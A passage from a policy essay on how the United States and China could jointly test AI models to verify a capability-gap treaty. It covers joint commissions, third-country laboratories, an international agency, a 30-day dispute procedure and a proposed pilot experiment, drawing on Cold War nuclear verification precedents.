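When each team tests both models, both teams find a gap of 170 points. But if each team tests only its rival's model, the official gap is 1,300 − 1,080, or 220 points. With a band of 200 points, the United States would be in breach because of a difference between the teams. Both teams should therefore test both models, as both sides' scientists did with the bombs in 1988. This removes the difference between the teams only if it is the same for both models. A Chinese team that is especially good with Chinese models would still distort the gap.

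Direct testing also leaves nobody to settle disputes. For years the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and the Soviet Union denied it, but the treaty gave nobody the power to decide who was right. Years of argument did little harm because both countries already had the weapons they wanted, but a finding about AI would be out of date in months.

The rival states could certify the tests through a joint commission. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and either country could use it to raise questions about compliance. Such bodies are good at clearing up misunderstandings, but each side usually has a veto. As with the renewal of tests, which side used its veto would depend on what happened if nothing was certified. The leader would block certification of a breach if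 it had to slow down only once a breach was certified, while the follower would block certification of parity if the leader had to wait until parity was certified.

The commission should vote before it knows the score. Its members would confirm that the testers used the right models, the agreed setup and valid test items. Approved software would then release the result automatically. A member could still object to the procedure in bad faith, but would have to guess which result the objection would block.

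**Third-country laboratories.** Outside laboratories could break ties, if the two states could find some they both trusted. Each state could strike names from a list, and a lottery could pick three from those left. The two would take the median of the three results, which protects them against a single bad one. Suppose the laboratories measure gaps of 170, 185 and 260 points. The average is 205, just outside a 200-point band, but the median is 185. (A real finding would also need the margins of error.)

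Very few countries may be suitable, because the role requires skilled testers and enough independence to displease both the United States and China. Singapore is the obvious candidate, since its institute has already tested a closed Google model on sealed chips, but it trades heavily with both countries and either could pressure it. Switzerland has long hosted sensitive negotiations but has much less experience testing advanced AI. The United States and China could help by paying to train testers in several countries now and using proficiency tests to decide who is ready.

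**An international agency** would have the most legitimacy, especially with countries that have no leading models but would suffer from a conflict over them. It could separate facts from blame as the OPCW does. The OPCW's laboratories report what they found, and a council of 41 member states considers what to do about it.

Agencies are slow to create. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. The United States and China, among others, have signed but not ratified it. Even so, its provisional organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. It sends the data to member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

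An AI agency could begin in the same modest way, by publishing test methods and certifying laboratories without ruling on parity. Giving it access to closed models would be much harder, because each additional nationality on its staff would add another way for secrets to leak. For an agreement between two countries, the extra legitimacy such an agency would bring is probably not worth the delay.

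Combining the second and third arrangements looks most workable. A joint commission would approve the procedure, and teams from both states would run the test together. Laboratories in third countries would be ready to repeat the test, but neither state would have to accept their scores unless the two teams disagreed.

### Settling a disputed score

If a finding is valid for only three months, one month is a reasonable limit for disputes over it.

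1. **Day 0.** Both states receive the total scores at the same moment. The joint panel seals two identical copies of the full record.
2. **By day 5.** A state that objects has to name a specific error, such as the wrong version of a model, a fault in the scaffold or a mistake in the calculation. It can't attack the items, which the panel has already approved.
3. **By day 15.** A third-country laboratory checks the record and repeats the disputed part. If the objection is that the testers missed some of a model's ability, the objecting state first has to demonstrate a better setup on practice items.
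4. **By day 30.** If the new result differs enough to change the finding, two more laboratories test both models on new items, and the median stands. Otherwise the first result does.

A leading state could still object just to delay its slowdown by a month. The treaty could discourage this by adding the lost days to the end of that state's pause. It could also allow for slight, accidental breaches, as the 1974 treaty did with its so-called "whoops" clause, which tolerated one or two a year. Without such a rule, an honest state near the limit would eventually appear to be cheating.

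This procedure can deal with a broken scaffold or the wrong file, but it can't settle a dispute like the one over Soviet nuclear tests, in which both sides accepted the seismic readings but disagreed about how to convert them into yields. To settle that kind of dispute, the states would need to have calibrated their testers beforehand.

### A joint experiment before any treaty

American and Chinese testers could begin with open-weight models, so that neither side would have to reveal secret weights. Each team would rate the same four models, two from each country, on an agreed set of items, then repeat the work in the other side's laboratory while its staff watched. The results would show how much the teams' ratings differ and whether either team gets better results from its own country's models. Mathematics and ordinary programming would be enough for a first attempt.

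James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right model, partly because the data for such talks don't exist. He spoke at a Washington event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), where he said he preferred standards and guidelines. A joint experiment fits that advice, since it would produce some of the missing data without committing either government to a limit.

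The main obstacle is that the testers barely know each other. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at conferences that both attended. American and Soviet weapons scientists had also never worked together before they prepared the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, later said the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.
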